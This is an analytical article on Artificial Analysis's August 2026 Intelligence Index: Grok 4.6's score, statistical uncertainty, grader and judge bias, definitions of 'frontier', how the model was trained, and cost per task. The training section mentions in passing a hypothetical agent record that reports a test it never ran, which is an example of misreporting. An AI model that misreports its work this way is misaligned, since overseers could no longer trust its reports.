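GPT-5.6 Sol's published figures are too sparse for the same calculation, but they suggest which way its score would move. Sol's rating on GDPval-AA was 1728 in SpaceXAI's table and 1748 when Artificial Analysis reported it in July, both below Grok 4.6's. Sol was probably behind on 𝜏³-Banking too, where only Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored higher than Grok 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis put Grok 4.6 level with the leading models. Since Sol reached the same total, it must have scored higher than Grok 4.6 on other tests, most likely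 the six that aren't agentic.

If so, Sol would move ahead once the agentic tests counted for less. Suppose the two models have exactly the same official score, and Sol's average on the agentic tests is *d* points below Grok 4.6's. Because each group carries half the weight, Sol's average on the other tests must be *d* points higher. With the agentic tests at one quarter, Sol's lead becomes:

0.75*d* − 0.25*d* = 0.5*d*

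For example, if Sol had scored 45% on 𝜏³-Banking and matched Grok 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, *d* would be about 2, and Sol would lead by about one point. The 45% is hypothetical, but Sol does lead in later results on the hard problems of a revised CritPt. It scores 56% in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*, compared with 40% for Grok 4.6 on that model's own page. On AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, however, Grok 4.6 leads by 1538 to 1479.

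### Trading physics for office work

In a weighted average, a strength in one area can offset a weakness in any other at a fixed rate. If Grok 4.6 had failed every CritPt problem, it would have lost 1.18 index points, and a GDPval-AA rating 118 points higher would have restored them. A model with that higher rating would beat the actual Grok 4.6 in about 66 of 100 comparisons of office work. The two models would have the same index score, even though one of them solved none of the CritPt physics problems.

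A weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the results together instead of adding them, penalizes low results more than the ordinary average does. With the official weights, it would give Grok 4.6 about 57.5. If the model failed every CritPt problem, the geometric mean would drop to zero, while the ordinary average would fall to 59.9. Zero seems far too low for a model that is good at almost everything else, especially since most users never need the research-level physics that CritPt tests.

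The best argument for using an ordinary average is that people use a general-purpose model for many kinds of work. If the weights matched a user's mix of tasks, the average would be roughly the share of those tasks the model completes. This interpretation holds for tests that make up 76% of the index's weight. It doesn't hold for GDPval-AA, whose percentage is a rescaled rating, or for the non-hallucination rate, which isn't a share of all the questions.

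Few users will have the mix of work that the official weights imply. Artificial Analysis cautions that the index may not apply directly to every use. It now publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, medicine and finance, with weights based on how often each ability comes up in the work. In its finance and accounting index, business knowledge, measured with AA-Omniscience, counts for 30%, and agentic office work for another 30%. In the August Intelligence Index, AA-Omniscience counted for 12%, spread over all its subjects, so an accountant and a programmer could reasonably rank the same models differently.

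## What a tie or a gap of two points can show

Artificial Analysis placed Grok 4.6 "in line with GPT-5.6 Sol". That can mean that the two scores round to the same number, that the tests can't detect a difference between the models, or that the models have the same abilities. The scores do round to the same number, and the gap between them is probably too small for the tests to detect, but the models' abilities are probably quite different.

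A rounded score of 61 covers anything from 60.5 to 61.5, so the two models could be almost a full point apart. For the same reason, Anthropic's one-point lead over Grok 4.6 with Fable 5 could be close to zero or close to two points, and its two-point lead with Opus 5 could be anything from one to three.

### How far chance could move the score

If Sierra had written a different set of 97 tasks for 𝜏³-Banking, Grok 4.6 would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of a score.

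Leaderboards typically don't report the uncertainty in their scores, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that calculates an interval for every model. The research group Epoch AI also lists lower and upper bounds for models in its capability index. Artificial Analysis publishes intervals for GDPval-AA and several other leaderboards, but not for the Intelligence Index.

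The task counts and Grok 4.6's results are enough for an approximate figure. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the possible ones, the standard error of its result is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 𝜏³-Banking, that is √(0.507 × 0.493 / 97), or 5.1 percentage points. With a weight of 14%, this becomes 0.71 index points.

The calculation for GDPval-AA is different because its result is an Elo rating. If the rating came from one comparison on each of the 220 tasks, against equally strong opponents, the win rate would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. That corresponds to about 23 Elo points, or 0.23 index points.

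| Component | Tasks or questions | Standard error of the result | In index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 𝜏³-Banking | 97 | 5.1 percentage points | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 3.4 | 0.54 |
| CritPt | 70 | 4.8 | 0.29 |
| AA-LCR | 100 | 3.9 | 0.24 |
| SciCode | 288 | 2.9 | 0.24 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 220 | 23 Elo points | 0.23 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
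| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination rate | about 3,200 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| **Index** | | | **1.04** |

The total is the square root of the sum of the squares rather than the plain sum, because good luck on one test often offsets bad luck on another. This total gives Grok 4.6 a 95% interval of about 59 to 63.

𝜏³-Banking and Terminal-Bench account for about three quarters of the variance (the squared standard error), with only 30% of the weight. Humanity's Last Exam has almost as much weight as 𝜏³-Banking but so many questions that it hardly matters here. If Sierra doubled the number of banking tasks, the standard error of the whole index would fall from 1.04 to about 0.91.

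The calculation is rough. It slightly understates the error for SciCode and AA-LCR, because several questions in these tests belong to the same problem or set of documents, and a model is likely to get them right or wrong together. It probably overstates the error for the tests that the firm runs several times.

### Another run or another set of tasks

A score can also change when a model repeats the same tasks, because a language model doesn't give the same answer every time. Averaging more runs reduces this variation, but not the variation that comes from which tasks are in the test. A model that can't handle disputed card payments will fail that task every time.

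The standard error of 1.04 assumes that Grok 4.6 either always passes or always fails a given task in the repeated tests, so the extra runs add no information. At the other extreme, every task in a test is equally hard for the model and chance decides each run. The 485 banking attempts would then be 485 separate pieces of evidence, and the standard error of the index would drop to 0.64. The true value lies between 0.64 and 1.04.

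The lower figure is also the most the score would typically vary if the firm repeated the same tasks. Even that much variation could easily turn a 61 into a 60 or a 62.

On other benchmarks, the choice of questions seems to matter more than variation between runs. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with only 37 questions, reports a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs and a total uncertainty of 0.17 on its own scale. The choice of questions must account for about 0.15. Epoch AI ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond 16 times and got 55%, plus or minus 3 percentage points. If all 3,168 answers had been independent, the standard error would have been 0.9 points. The published 3 points is much closer to the 3.5 expected from asking 198 questions once.

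Which figure to use depends on what one wants to know. Someone interested only in how the model does on these 97 banking tasks can ignore how the tasks were chosen. Most people want to know how it would do on similar work, and for that the choice of tasks matters.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Grok 4.6 and Sol took the same tasks, so if the banking tasks happened to be unusually hard, both models lost points and the difference between their scores hardly changed. If each model had taken a separate random set of tasks, the standard error of that difference would be 1.04 × √2, or about 1.5 points.

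Suppose model A passes 50 of 100 tasks and model B passes 44. Both pass 40 of them, A alone passes ten, and B alone passes four. Treating the two results as separate samples gives the gap of 6 percentage points a standard error of 7 points. A paired comparison uses only the 14 tasks that one model passed and the other failed. This nearly halves the standard error, to 3.7 points, but the gap still isn't convincing.

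*TerraBench* (2026), which tests agents that work with data about the Earth, drew 2,000 random sets of its items, allowing repeats within a set, and calculated the difference between two models on each set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Qwen3.5-35B by 0.193 on a score for tool use, with a 95% interval from 0.172 to 0.214. The paper treats the lead as reliable because the interval excludes zero.

For the Intelligence Index, the gain in precision depends on how closely two models' successes coincide. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, and each score has a standard error of 1.04, then the standard error of the difference is:

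1.04 × √(2(1 − *r*))

This figure falls to 1.04 points at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.66 at 0.8. Finding the real correlation would require task-by-task results for both models, but the August announcement gives only totals and a few test results. The leading models probably fail many of the same tasks, so 1.5 points is likely too high.

Grok 4.6 and Sol are less than a point apart, so the index can't reliably separate them under any of these assumptions. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, because with a standard error of about one point, either model could be two points better on a larger set of similar tasks.

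The firm did compare models statistically on one test, GDPval-AA, and found Grok 4.6 "statistically indistinguishable" from Fable 5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max because their confidence intervals overlapped. Overlap is a crude criterion because intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. If each rating had a margin of 46 points, the intervals of two models 80 points apart would overlap, yet the margin for the difference would be only about 65 points, even without pairing. But Grok 4.6 and Fable 5 were just 12 points apart in SpaceXAI's table, so they would almost certainly be indistinguishable under a better criterion too.

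GDPval-AA's intervals may also be too narrow. Each model does each task once, and Artificial Analysis then collects many comparisons of the same files. More comparisons narrow the interval, but they don't measure how the model's work would differ on a second attempt. For Code2Video-AA, a similar test of video design, the firm warns that its intervals leave out variation across tasks and repeated runs. It gives no such warning for GDPval-AA, but the same problem could apply.

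### Equal totals, different abilities

A tie on the index can hide differences on individual tests that are easy to detect. Suppose Sol scored 7.1 percentage points lower than Grok 4.6 on 𝜏³-Banking and 8.3 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. Each difference is worth one index point, so they would cancel. The banking difference would be only about one standard error from zero, but the exam difference would be more than five, so a reader could be confident that Sol was better at expert-level questions despite the tie.

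Results on Humanity's Last Exam do separate Grok 4.6 from Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 53.3% in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and Grok 4.6 later scored 44.1%. Different models graded the two results, but a gap of nine points on 2,158 questions is about six standard errors. The gap is worth 1.1 index points, slightly more than Fable 5's published lead.

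There is less evidence on Sol because fewer of its August results are public. Artificial Analysis (2026) added GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, to the index in September. Sol came second on it, while Grok 4.6 was not in the top three. Sol also has a lower rating on GDPval-AA and leads on software engineering and the revised CritPt, so the two models are unlikely to have the same abilities.

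### How much the grading matters

Standard errors account for chance variation in the choice of tasks and between runs, but not for grading mistakes. If a grader misreads the way one model writes its final answers, it may do so on every question, and adding more questions won't reduce this error.

The change to version 4.1.1 of the index on 6 August moved most models' scores by less than a point. However, it raised Muse Spark 1.2's score, which Artificial Analysis measured at the xhigh setting, by 2.7 points, more than Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6.

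If the gain came entirely from the three tests with a new grader, Muse Spark's scores on them must have risen by about nine percentage points on average. If it came entirely from 𝜏³-Banking, its score there must have risen by 19 points. The firm didn't publish a breakdown. The old graders on the three tests may have rejected many of the model's correct answers, but it is equally possible that the problem was with the old banking grader.

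The same models stayed at the top after the change, and Grok 4.6 and its rivals were all listed on version 4.1.1. Still, a grading problem that shifted one model's score by one point would be enough to change the order, and it would not show up in a confidence interval.

### Whether judges favour their own family

A model judge might prefer answers from its own lab. Researchers can test for this by giving judges pairs of answers of equal quality, since a judge that often picks its own lab's model may do so because that model is better. Among 20 mainstream models tested this way, the more capable ones often had a stronger preference for their own answers. This is a concern for a firm that uses some of the best available models as judges.

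The three judges on GDPval-AA probably came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. SpaceXAI had no judge, so any bias toward models from a judge's own company would have counted against Grok 4.6.

The panel limits the effect of any one judge's bias. If OpenAI's judge gave OpenAI's models ten undeserved wins in every 100 comparisons it decided, their overall win rate would rise by about 3.3 percentage points, because that judge decides only a third of the comparisons. That is equivalent to about 23 Elo points, or 0.23 index points, which would matter in a tie but not much in a gap of two points.

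The three tests graded by GPT-5.6 Luna, which make up 30% of the index, are harder to assess because Luna comes from the same family as Sol. Luna works from an answer key, which leaves less room for taste than comparing two slide decks. It agrees well with human graders on average, but its few errors could still favour one lab. If Luna were lenient enough to raise Sol's results by one percentage point on all three tests, Sol would gain 0.3 index points.

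Artificial Analysis has since checked a different panel for this bias. Models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Anthropic judge its version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, and the firm found "minimal bias" toward their own model families. This is reassuring, but those judges are newer and grade work against a list of criteria, so the result may not apply to judges that choose between two pieces of office work.

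Model judges play no part in Terminal-Bench, SciCode, CritPt or GPQA Diamond, which together make up 36% of the index.

### High against max

Grok 4.6 scored 61 at the high setting, while Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 ran at max. Artificial Analysis (2026) still listed the four models with these settings in September, when Fable 5.1 took first place with 66. Grok 4.6 has no max setting, but its xhigh setting is one step above the one used here.

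Rebuilding the total with later xhigh results for most components gives 60 or 61, which shows no sign that Grok 4.6 could have scored higher.

The August ranking therefore compares particular configurations, and a user who runs Sol at medium effort can't expect a score of 61. Prompts and other test settings can matter even more. Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI reported 55% for the same model and attributes the gap to differences in settings. Artificial Analysis uses the same instructions for all models, which removes much of this problem from its ranking.

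### Fable 5's fallback model

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the safety checks that trigger Fable 5's fallback cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A document could therefore trigger a fallback in the middle of an agentic task. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically. Developers using the API have to turn switching on, or they get no answer to a flagged request.

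This means that anyone who tests the model must either pass the question to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis turned the fallback on, so its score reflects what a customer with the same setup would get, rather than the performance of Fable 5 alone.

In June, the fallbacks occurred mainly on GPQA Diamond, AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, where The Decoder reports a rate of 9%. Many questions in these benchmarks are about biology and chemistry, and Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of only 2% on GDPval-AA.

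If the firm had counted the questions that went to Opus 4.8 as failures, Fable 5 would have lost a net of about one index point, which is its entire lead over Grok 4.6. This rough estimate assumes that 9% of the questions in all three tests went to Opus 4.8, which answered 90% of those from GPQA Diamond correctly and half of the others. Fable 5 would have lost about 0.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.5 on GPQA Diamond and 0.4 on AA-Omniscience accuracy, but regained a few tenths on the non-hallucination rate because a refusal isn't a wrong answer.

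The fallback can also lower the score, since Opus 4.8 is weaker than Fable 5, which might have answered more of the flagged questions correctly. But so few questions are affected that the loss is probably only a few tenths of a point.

On 7 August, just before Grok 4.6 came out, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The remaining fallbacks went to the newer Opus 5. It is unclear from the August comparison whether Fable 5's score of 62 predates this update, so customers that week may have had a slightly better system than the one Artificial Analysis tested.

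### Which gaps are large enough

The table below shows three gaps, each divided by the standard error of the difference, assuming a cautious standard error of 1.04 for each model. A result of about two or more usually counts as a detectable difference.

| Gap in index points | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
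| 5 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 7.6 |

A one-point gap isn't enough to rank two models. This applies to Fable 5 at 62 and Grok 4.6 at 61, and also to Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, which was probably at 60. The higher score is still weak evidence that a model is better, but the fallback makes that evidence even weaker for Fable 5.

Opus 5's two-point lead over Grok 4.6 and Sol is a borderline case. *MÖVE* treats models as indistinguishable from the leader if they score above the lower end of the leader's confidence interval. With a margin of error of two points, the lower end of Opus 5's interval would be 61, the score of both Grok 4.6 and Sol. Opus 5 is probably the better model overall, but the total score alone doesn't establish that.

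One component of the index gives stronger evidence of a difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Opus 5 at 1861 on GDPval-AA in July, 108 points above Grok 4.6's August rating. That gap is about three standard errors and accounts for roughly half of Opus 5's two-point lead on the index. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Opus 5 was better at those office tasks, at least according to the judges.

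The five-point gain over Grok 4.5 is much more certain. It is more than three standard errors even if the two models' results are unrelated, which is unlikely for successive models from one lab. Using the later 𝜏³-Banking figure reduces the gain to about four points, which is still 2.7 standard errors on the same assumption.

Most of that confidence comes from GDPval-AA, where the two Groks are 227 Elo points apart, almost seven standard errors. The gains of 8.6 percentage points on 𝜏³-Banking and 6.8 on Terminal-Bench are each only a little over one standard error if the results are independent. Grok 4.6 very probably did better office work than its predecessor, but the evidence that it was better at serving bank customers or working in a terminal is much weaker.

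## What it meant to return to the frontier

Artificial Analysis wrote that Grok 4.6 had brought SpaceXAI back to "the frontier" but did not define the term. It has at least four common meanings, and Grok 4.6 fits some better than others.

| Meaning of "frontier" | Members in August 2026 | Grok 4.6 (61) | Kimi K3 (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single best model | Claude Opus 5 | No | No |
| Every model within the margin of error of the best | Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 | Just inside | Just outside |
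| The best model of each leading lab | Opus 5, Sol, Grok 4.6, perhaps Kimi K3 | Yes | Only if Moonshot AI is a leading lab |
| The best models that people can buy | Depends on the cutoff | Yes, unless only first place counts | Depends on the cutoff |

The figure of 60 for Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Its article *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (刘, 2026) said Grok 4.6 had caught up with OpenAI overnight.

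If the frontier includes only the best model, Grok 4.6 was not on it, and neither were Sol and Fable 5. This definition is easy to apply, but a chance difference in scores can change which model qualifies.

With a margin of error of about two points, the cutoff is about 61, so whether Grok 4.6 clears it depends on decimals that Artificial Analysis doesn't publish. Kimi K3 falls short in almost every case. But the index can't reliably separate Kimi K3 from Grok 4.6 either, because neighboring scores can be too close to tell apart even when the highest and lowest scores clearly differ.

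Artificial Analysis was probably ranking labs, since it placed SpaceXAI "alongside OpenAI, behind only Anthropic". Such a ranking counts only each lab's best model, so it leaves out Fable 5 because Anthropic has a better one. Anthropic is first with 63, OpenAI and SpaceXAI are tied for second with 61, and Moonshot is fourth with 60. The ranking still needs a rule for which labs are "leading", since every lab has a best model.

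A frontier made up of models on sale leaves out those the labs have not released. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reports that the leading labs had more capable models waiting, including some they considered too sensitive to release. Grok 4.6 therefore matched the best model OpenAI was selling, which may not have been OpenAI's best model. Artificial Analysis' *AI 趋势*, a page of AI trend charts, compares each lab's highest score and marks models that have no public API.

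### If 61 is on the frontier, why not 60?

In July, Artificial Analysis called the release of Kimi K3 one of four "frontier launches" in eight days. The model scored 57 on version 4.1 of the index, three points behind Fable 5. The press used similar language, though Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model does real work. In August, on version 4.1.1, Kimi K3 was again three points behind the leader, so if it was on the frontier in July, it probably still was in August.

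The July standard was generous. To qualify, a lab needed a model that scored above 50, when the leader scored 60. A model equally far behind the leader in August would have scored about 54, so even Grok 4.5, which scored 56, would have qualified.

But the firm also used "frontier" more strictly that month. It listed Sol, one point behind Fable 5, as an example of "near-frontier intelligence" that had become cheaper. On 8 July Artificial Analysis had used both terms for Grok 4.5, writing that it brought SpaceXAI to the frontier and that it was cheap to run for "near-frontier intelligence". In August the firm placed Grok 4.6 on the frontier with a gap of two points, wider than the gap at which it had called Sol near-frontier in July.

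The scores alone give no good reason to call Grok 4.6, at 61, a frontier model and Kimi K3, at 60, something less. A cutoff two points below the leader admits only Grok 4.6, and a cutoff three points below admits both. Someone might defend leaving Kimi K3 out by arguing that if 60 gets in for being close to 61, then 59 should get in for being close to 60, and so on down the ranking. This is a good reason to choose a cutoff in advance, but it doesn't help decide where the cutoff should be.

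### Grok's earlier scores

SpaceXAI had clearly been on the frontier once before, when it was called xAI. Grok 4 took first place in July 2025 with a score of 73. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it in August, when the index was on version 2.2. The table uses the version dates published by Artificial Analysis and compares each score with the highest score on the same version.

| Date | Model | Index version | Score | Leader's score | Gap |
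|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 2.0 | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 Beta | 4.0 | 48 | 57 | 9 |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.3 | 4.0 | 53 | 65 (in June) | 12 |
| June 2026 | Grok 4.3 | 4.1 | 38 | 60 | 22 |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 4.1 | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 4.1.1 | 56 | 63 | 7 |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 4.1.1 | 61 | 63 | 2 |

Each version of the index has its own tests and weights, so the fall from 73 to 61 doesn't mean that Grok got worse. The best models of January 2026 also scored 73 on version 3.0, and VentureBeat reported that they scored 50 or less on version 4.0. Grok's gap to the leader is a better guide, though it also depends on the version.

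The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* puts Grok 4.20 Beta six points above Grok 4 on version 4.0 of the index. Grok 4 must therefore have scored about 42 on that version. That put it 15 points behind the leaders of March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, eight months after the same model had ranked first.

At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) reported a score of 53 for the new model, four points more than the latest version of Grok 4.20. In May, according to 刘, Grok 4.3 ranked only 17th.

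Grok 4.3's score of 38 follows from either of two announcements. In July, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.5 a score of 54, 16 points above Grok 4.3, and in August it gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, 23 points above Grok 4.3.

Grok 4.3 lost 15 points when Artificial Analysis revised the index in June, while Fable 5 lost only about five. The revision removed two tests on which Grok 4.3 had scored well: a simulated telecoms support desk (98%) and a test of following instructions (81%). Other leading models probably did well on them too, so their removal can't fully explain Grok's larger drop. The new version also gave more weight to agentic tasks, and in April Grok 4.3 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 276 Elo points on GDPval-AA. The 23-point gain reported in August starts from the lower, revised score, so the comeback looks steeper than it would have from a gap of 12 points.

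Most of it happened in July. On version 4.1.1, Grok 4.5 accounts for 18 of the 23 points and Grok 4.6 for five.

"Back" most likely refers to Grok 4's first place in 2025, though it could refer to a much shorter absence. On 8 July SpaceXAI was the third-best lab, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but eight days later Kimi K3 pushed it down to fourth. By then Grok 4.5 had also slipped from fourth to about seventh among individual models. Labs don't keep their places on the frontier for long, and Google, which shared the lead in March, was not among the six labs that Artificial Analysis counted in July.

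### How SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Grok 4.6 probably has the same pretrained base as Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI doesn't mention a new one, and *Grok 4.6 catches up on benchmarks but loses its edge*, a written summary of a video by the developer Theo, states that there was none. SpaceXAI describes three steps after pretraining.

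In a longer supplemental run, the model continued to predict tokens, but on a more carefully chosen collection of text. This included material written by other models on reasoning and advanced technical concepts, as well as "high-quality engineering data". SpaceXAI also improved the optimizer, the algorithm that sets how much to adjust each of the model's weights after a batch of examples. A better optimizer lets a model learn more from the same text.

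In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate new examples of good work. For an agent, each example records a whole job. If the job is to fix a slow web page, the record might contain the model's reasoning, the files it opened, the change it made, the speed test it ran afterwards and its final message to the user.

SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 produce these records again, at different effort settings and in different harnesses, for tasks in science, software and office work. Other models then checked the records, and SpaceXAI discarded the problematic ones. It didn't define "problematic", but a record in which the model reports a successful test it never ran would be an obvious candidate. The variety of harnesses may have helped on the index, where Grok 4.6 ran in Stirrup and Terminus 2 instead of SpaceXAI's own software.

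**Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks.** A model that only imitates Grok 4.5 is unlikely to become much better than it. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a program or a judge scores the result, and the training makes the steps that led to good results more likely. SpaceXAI's tasks covered office work, coding, computer-aided design, web development and kernel optimisation, which means speeding up the small programs that do the calculations on an AI chip. Kernels suit this training because a computer can check that their output is correct and measure their speed.

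The tasks have to be hard enough. If the model succeeds in three of eight attempts at a task, the training can favour what those three did differently. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, there is usually nothing to compare. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* explains that, for the previous model, the two companies dealt with this by designing many problems that even the best models failed. Engineers specified each problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the practice environment.

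### What Cursor contributed

SpaceX agreed in June to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* (Soni and Sophia) describes the purchase as a way into the lucrative market for business AI tools. According to 刘, Musk had admitted that his AI company was behind in coding.

The purchase itself came too late to explain either model. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, dates the completion to 14 August, two days after Grok 4.6's release, and Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, reported it the next day. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) prematurely described Cursor as acquired, while Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, more accurately called it a "soon-to-be subsidiary".

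Before the deal closed, Cursor had already trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI and supplied trillions of tokens of data on how people use code and software tools. Finished code on the internet gives a model examples of good programs. Cursor's data can also show the steps a developer took to write one, such as rejecting an agent's first edit, running the tests and asking for a smaller change. In a post collected by Backlist, Musk wrote that a lot of this data had gone into the supplementary training of a new base model, and that more was to come. He put the model at 1.5 trillion parameters, the size he later gave for Grok 4.5.

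It is less certain how much of Cursor's data went into Grok 4.6, because the release post doesn't name the source of the model's engineering data. Cursor very likely provided some, since it released the model jointly with SpaceXAI and Musk had promised more of Cursor's data.

Cursor disclosed that an old copy of its code had accidentally ended up in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, the company's coding test. It didn't know how large the advantage was and said it had removed the data for future models. CursorBench isn't part of the Intelligence Index, so this is no reason to doubt the score of 61.

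### Why no single change explains the gain

Grok improved a lot once its developer began working with Cursor, but the partnership may not explain all of the improvement. Grok 4.5 was also three times the size of Grok 4.3, and larger models usually know more. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 35% to 52% between the two models, which may have had more to do with size than with records of people editing code.

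Model size probably didn't contribute to Grok 4.6's five-point gain, but SpaceXAI changed the length and data of the supplemental run, the optimizer, the fine-tuning examples and the reinforcement learning tasks. To measure how much each change contributed, it would have to train several copies of the model, each with one change left out, and run the index on all of them. It has published no such comparison. Even that might not divide the five points neatly, since the changes can depend on each other. For example, reinforcement learning on hard tasks works only if earlier training has produced a model that sometimes succeeds at them.

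About nine tenths of the improvement came from agentic tests. Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks would likely produce this pattern, but more data on how developers and agents use tools would likely produce a similar one, so the pattern doesn't settle what caused the gains either.

Grok 4.6 also reasons for longer than Grok 4.5. LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model* reports that its reasoning was five to eight times as long on a set of biology tasks. Models often score higher when they reason more, so part of the gain may have come from using more tokens on each task. 刘 also warned against crediting the acquisition alone, and named computing power, data, training methods and engineering as joint causes.

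### How people received the result

Much of the press treated August as a comeback. Axios wrote that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had "muscled their way back into AI's elite ranks". Meta had released cheap models that same week, including one small enough for a laptop. 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* described the company as repairing Grok's reputation. VentureBeat's *SpaceXAI debuts Grok 4.6* called the model joint third in the world, matching its rank on the index.

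Musk went further, calling the model "objectively" number one when intelligence, speed and cost are all considered, according to 刘. He also shared about ten posts praising it in the two hours after the release. There is no objective way to combine the three measures. Someone who needs the best possible answer and doesn't mind the price would still choose Opus 5, and someone with a million simple requests might want a much cheaper model than Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis did place Grok 4.6 among the models that no rival beats on both score and cost, but several models can hold that position at once.

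In July, Musk had promoted Grok 4.5 as a faster and cheaper alternative to Anthropic's Opus models, but Theo doubted that Grok 4.6 had the same advantages. He said it used at least 30% more tokens per run than Grok 4.5, which made it slower and about twice as expensive per task. He accepted that it was smarter but found it less useful for his own work.

"I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic," John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios about SpaceXAI. His view is compatible with a tie on the index, since a lab can match a rival's current product and still be behind in what it will release next. A Meta employee told Axios that Meta, too, still felt behind the leading labs in model quality and development.

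Forkast argued that the tie with Sol concealed an uneven model that "falters in foundational coding performance". Its evidence included Grok 4.6's score of 26% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, compared with 34.6% for Sol. This is a real weakness, but the index used version 2.1, on which Grok 4.6 was level with the leaders at 88.4%. "Falters" is also a strong word, given that Grok 4.6's predecessor scored only 15.7% on version 3.0.

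The biology software company LatchBio had more direct evidence because it ran the model itself. The day after the release, it reported on 1,716 attempts at short biology tasks and placed Grok 4.6 roughly level with Opus 5 and Sol, at a far lower cost. The model had become better at avoiding statistical mistakes but did worse than Grok 4.5 on SpatialBench, one of the benchmarks.

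## How much the model cost per task

Artificial Analysis reported on 12 August that Grok 4.6 cost an average of $0.84 per task in the index, the same as Kimi K3, although Moonshot charges two and a half times as much per output token for Kimi K3 as SpaceXAI does for Grok 4.6. The cost of a task depends on how many tokens of each kind a model uses as well as on their prices.

### From token prices to a bill

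Labs charge separately for three kinds of token. Input tokens are the text a model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes, including its reasoning. Cached input is text that the provider processed for an earlier request and kept in memory, so it charges less when the model reads it again. The cost of a task in dollars, with prices per million tokens, is:

cost = (new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price) / 1,000,000

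These are August prices, except for Kimi K3's, which come from a slightly later Artificial Analysis comparison, *Kimi K3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | $2 | $0.50 | $6 | $1.35 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $0.30 | $6 | $1.21 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $0.30 | $15 | $2.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $3.85 |
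| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $0.50 | $30 | $4.35 |

The blended price uses Artificial Analysis's formula for quick comparisons, which assumes seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for every output token.

Artificial Analysis praised SpaceXAI for keeping its headline prices flat. Those prices, for new input and output, were at least 60% below those of Opus 5 and Sol. But SpaceXAI raised the price of cached input by two thirds from Grok 4.5, which made it the same as both rivals'.

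Agents use a lot of cached input, because each new request contains the whole conversation so far. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each of its 50 turns adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes half. By the end the model has read 2.95 million tokens, although only 108,000 of them were new. If the cache works perfectly, the bill looks like this:

| | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.6 at the old cached price | Claude Opus 5 |
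|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.22 | $0.22 | $0.68 |
| Cached input | $1.42 | $0.85 | $1.42 |
| Output | $0.30 | $0.30 | $1.25 |
| **Total** | **$1.94** | **$1.37** | **$3.35** |

The last column includes the 25% that Anthropic adds to the input price for storing text in the cache. The higher cached price makes this task 41% more expensive. Grok 4.6 still costs 42% less than Opus 5 for the task, though its output price is 76% lower.

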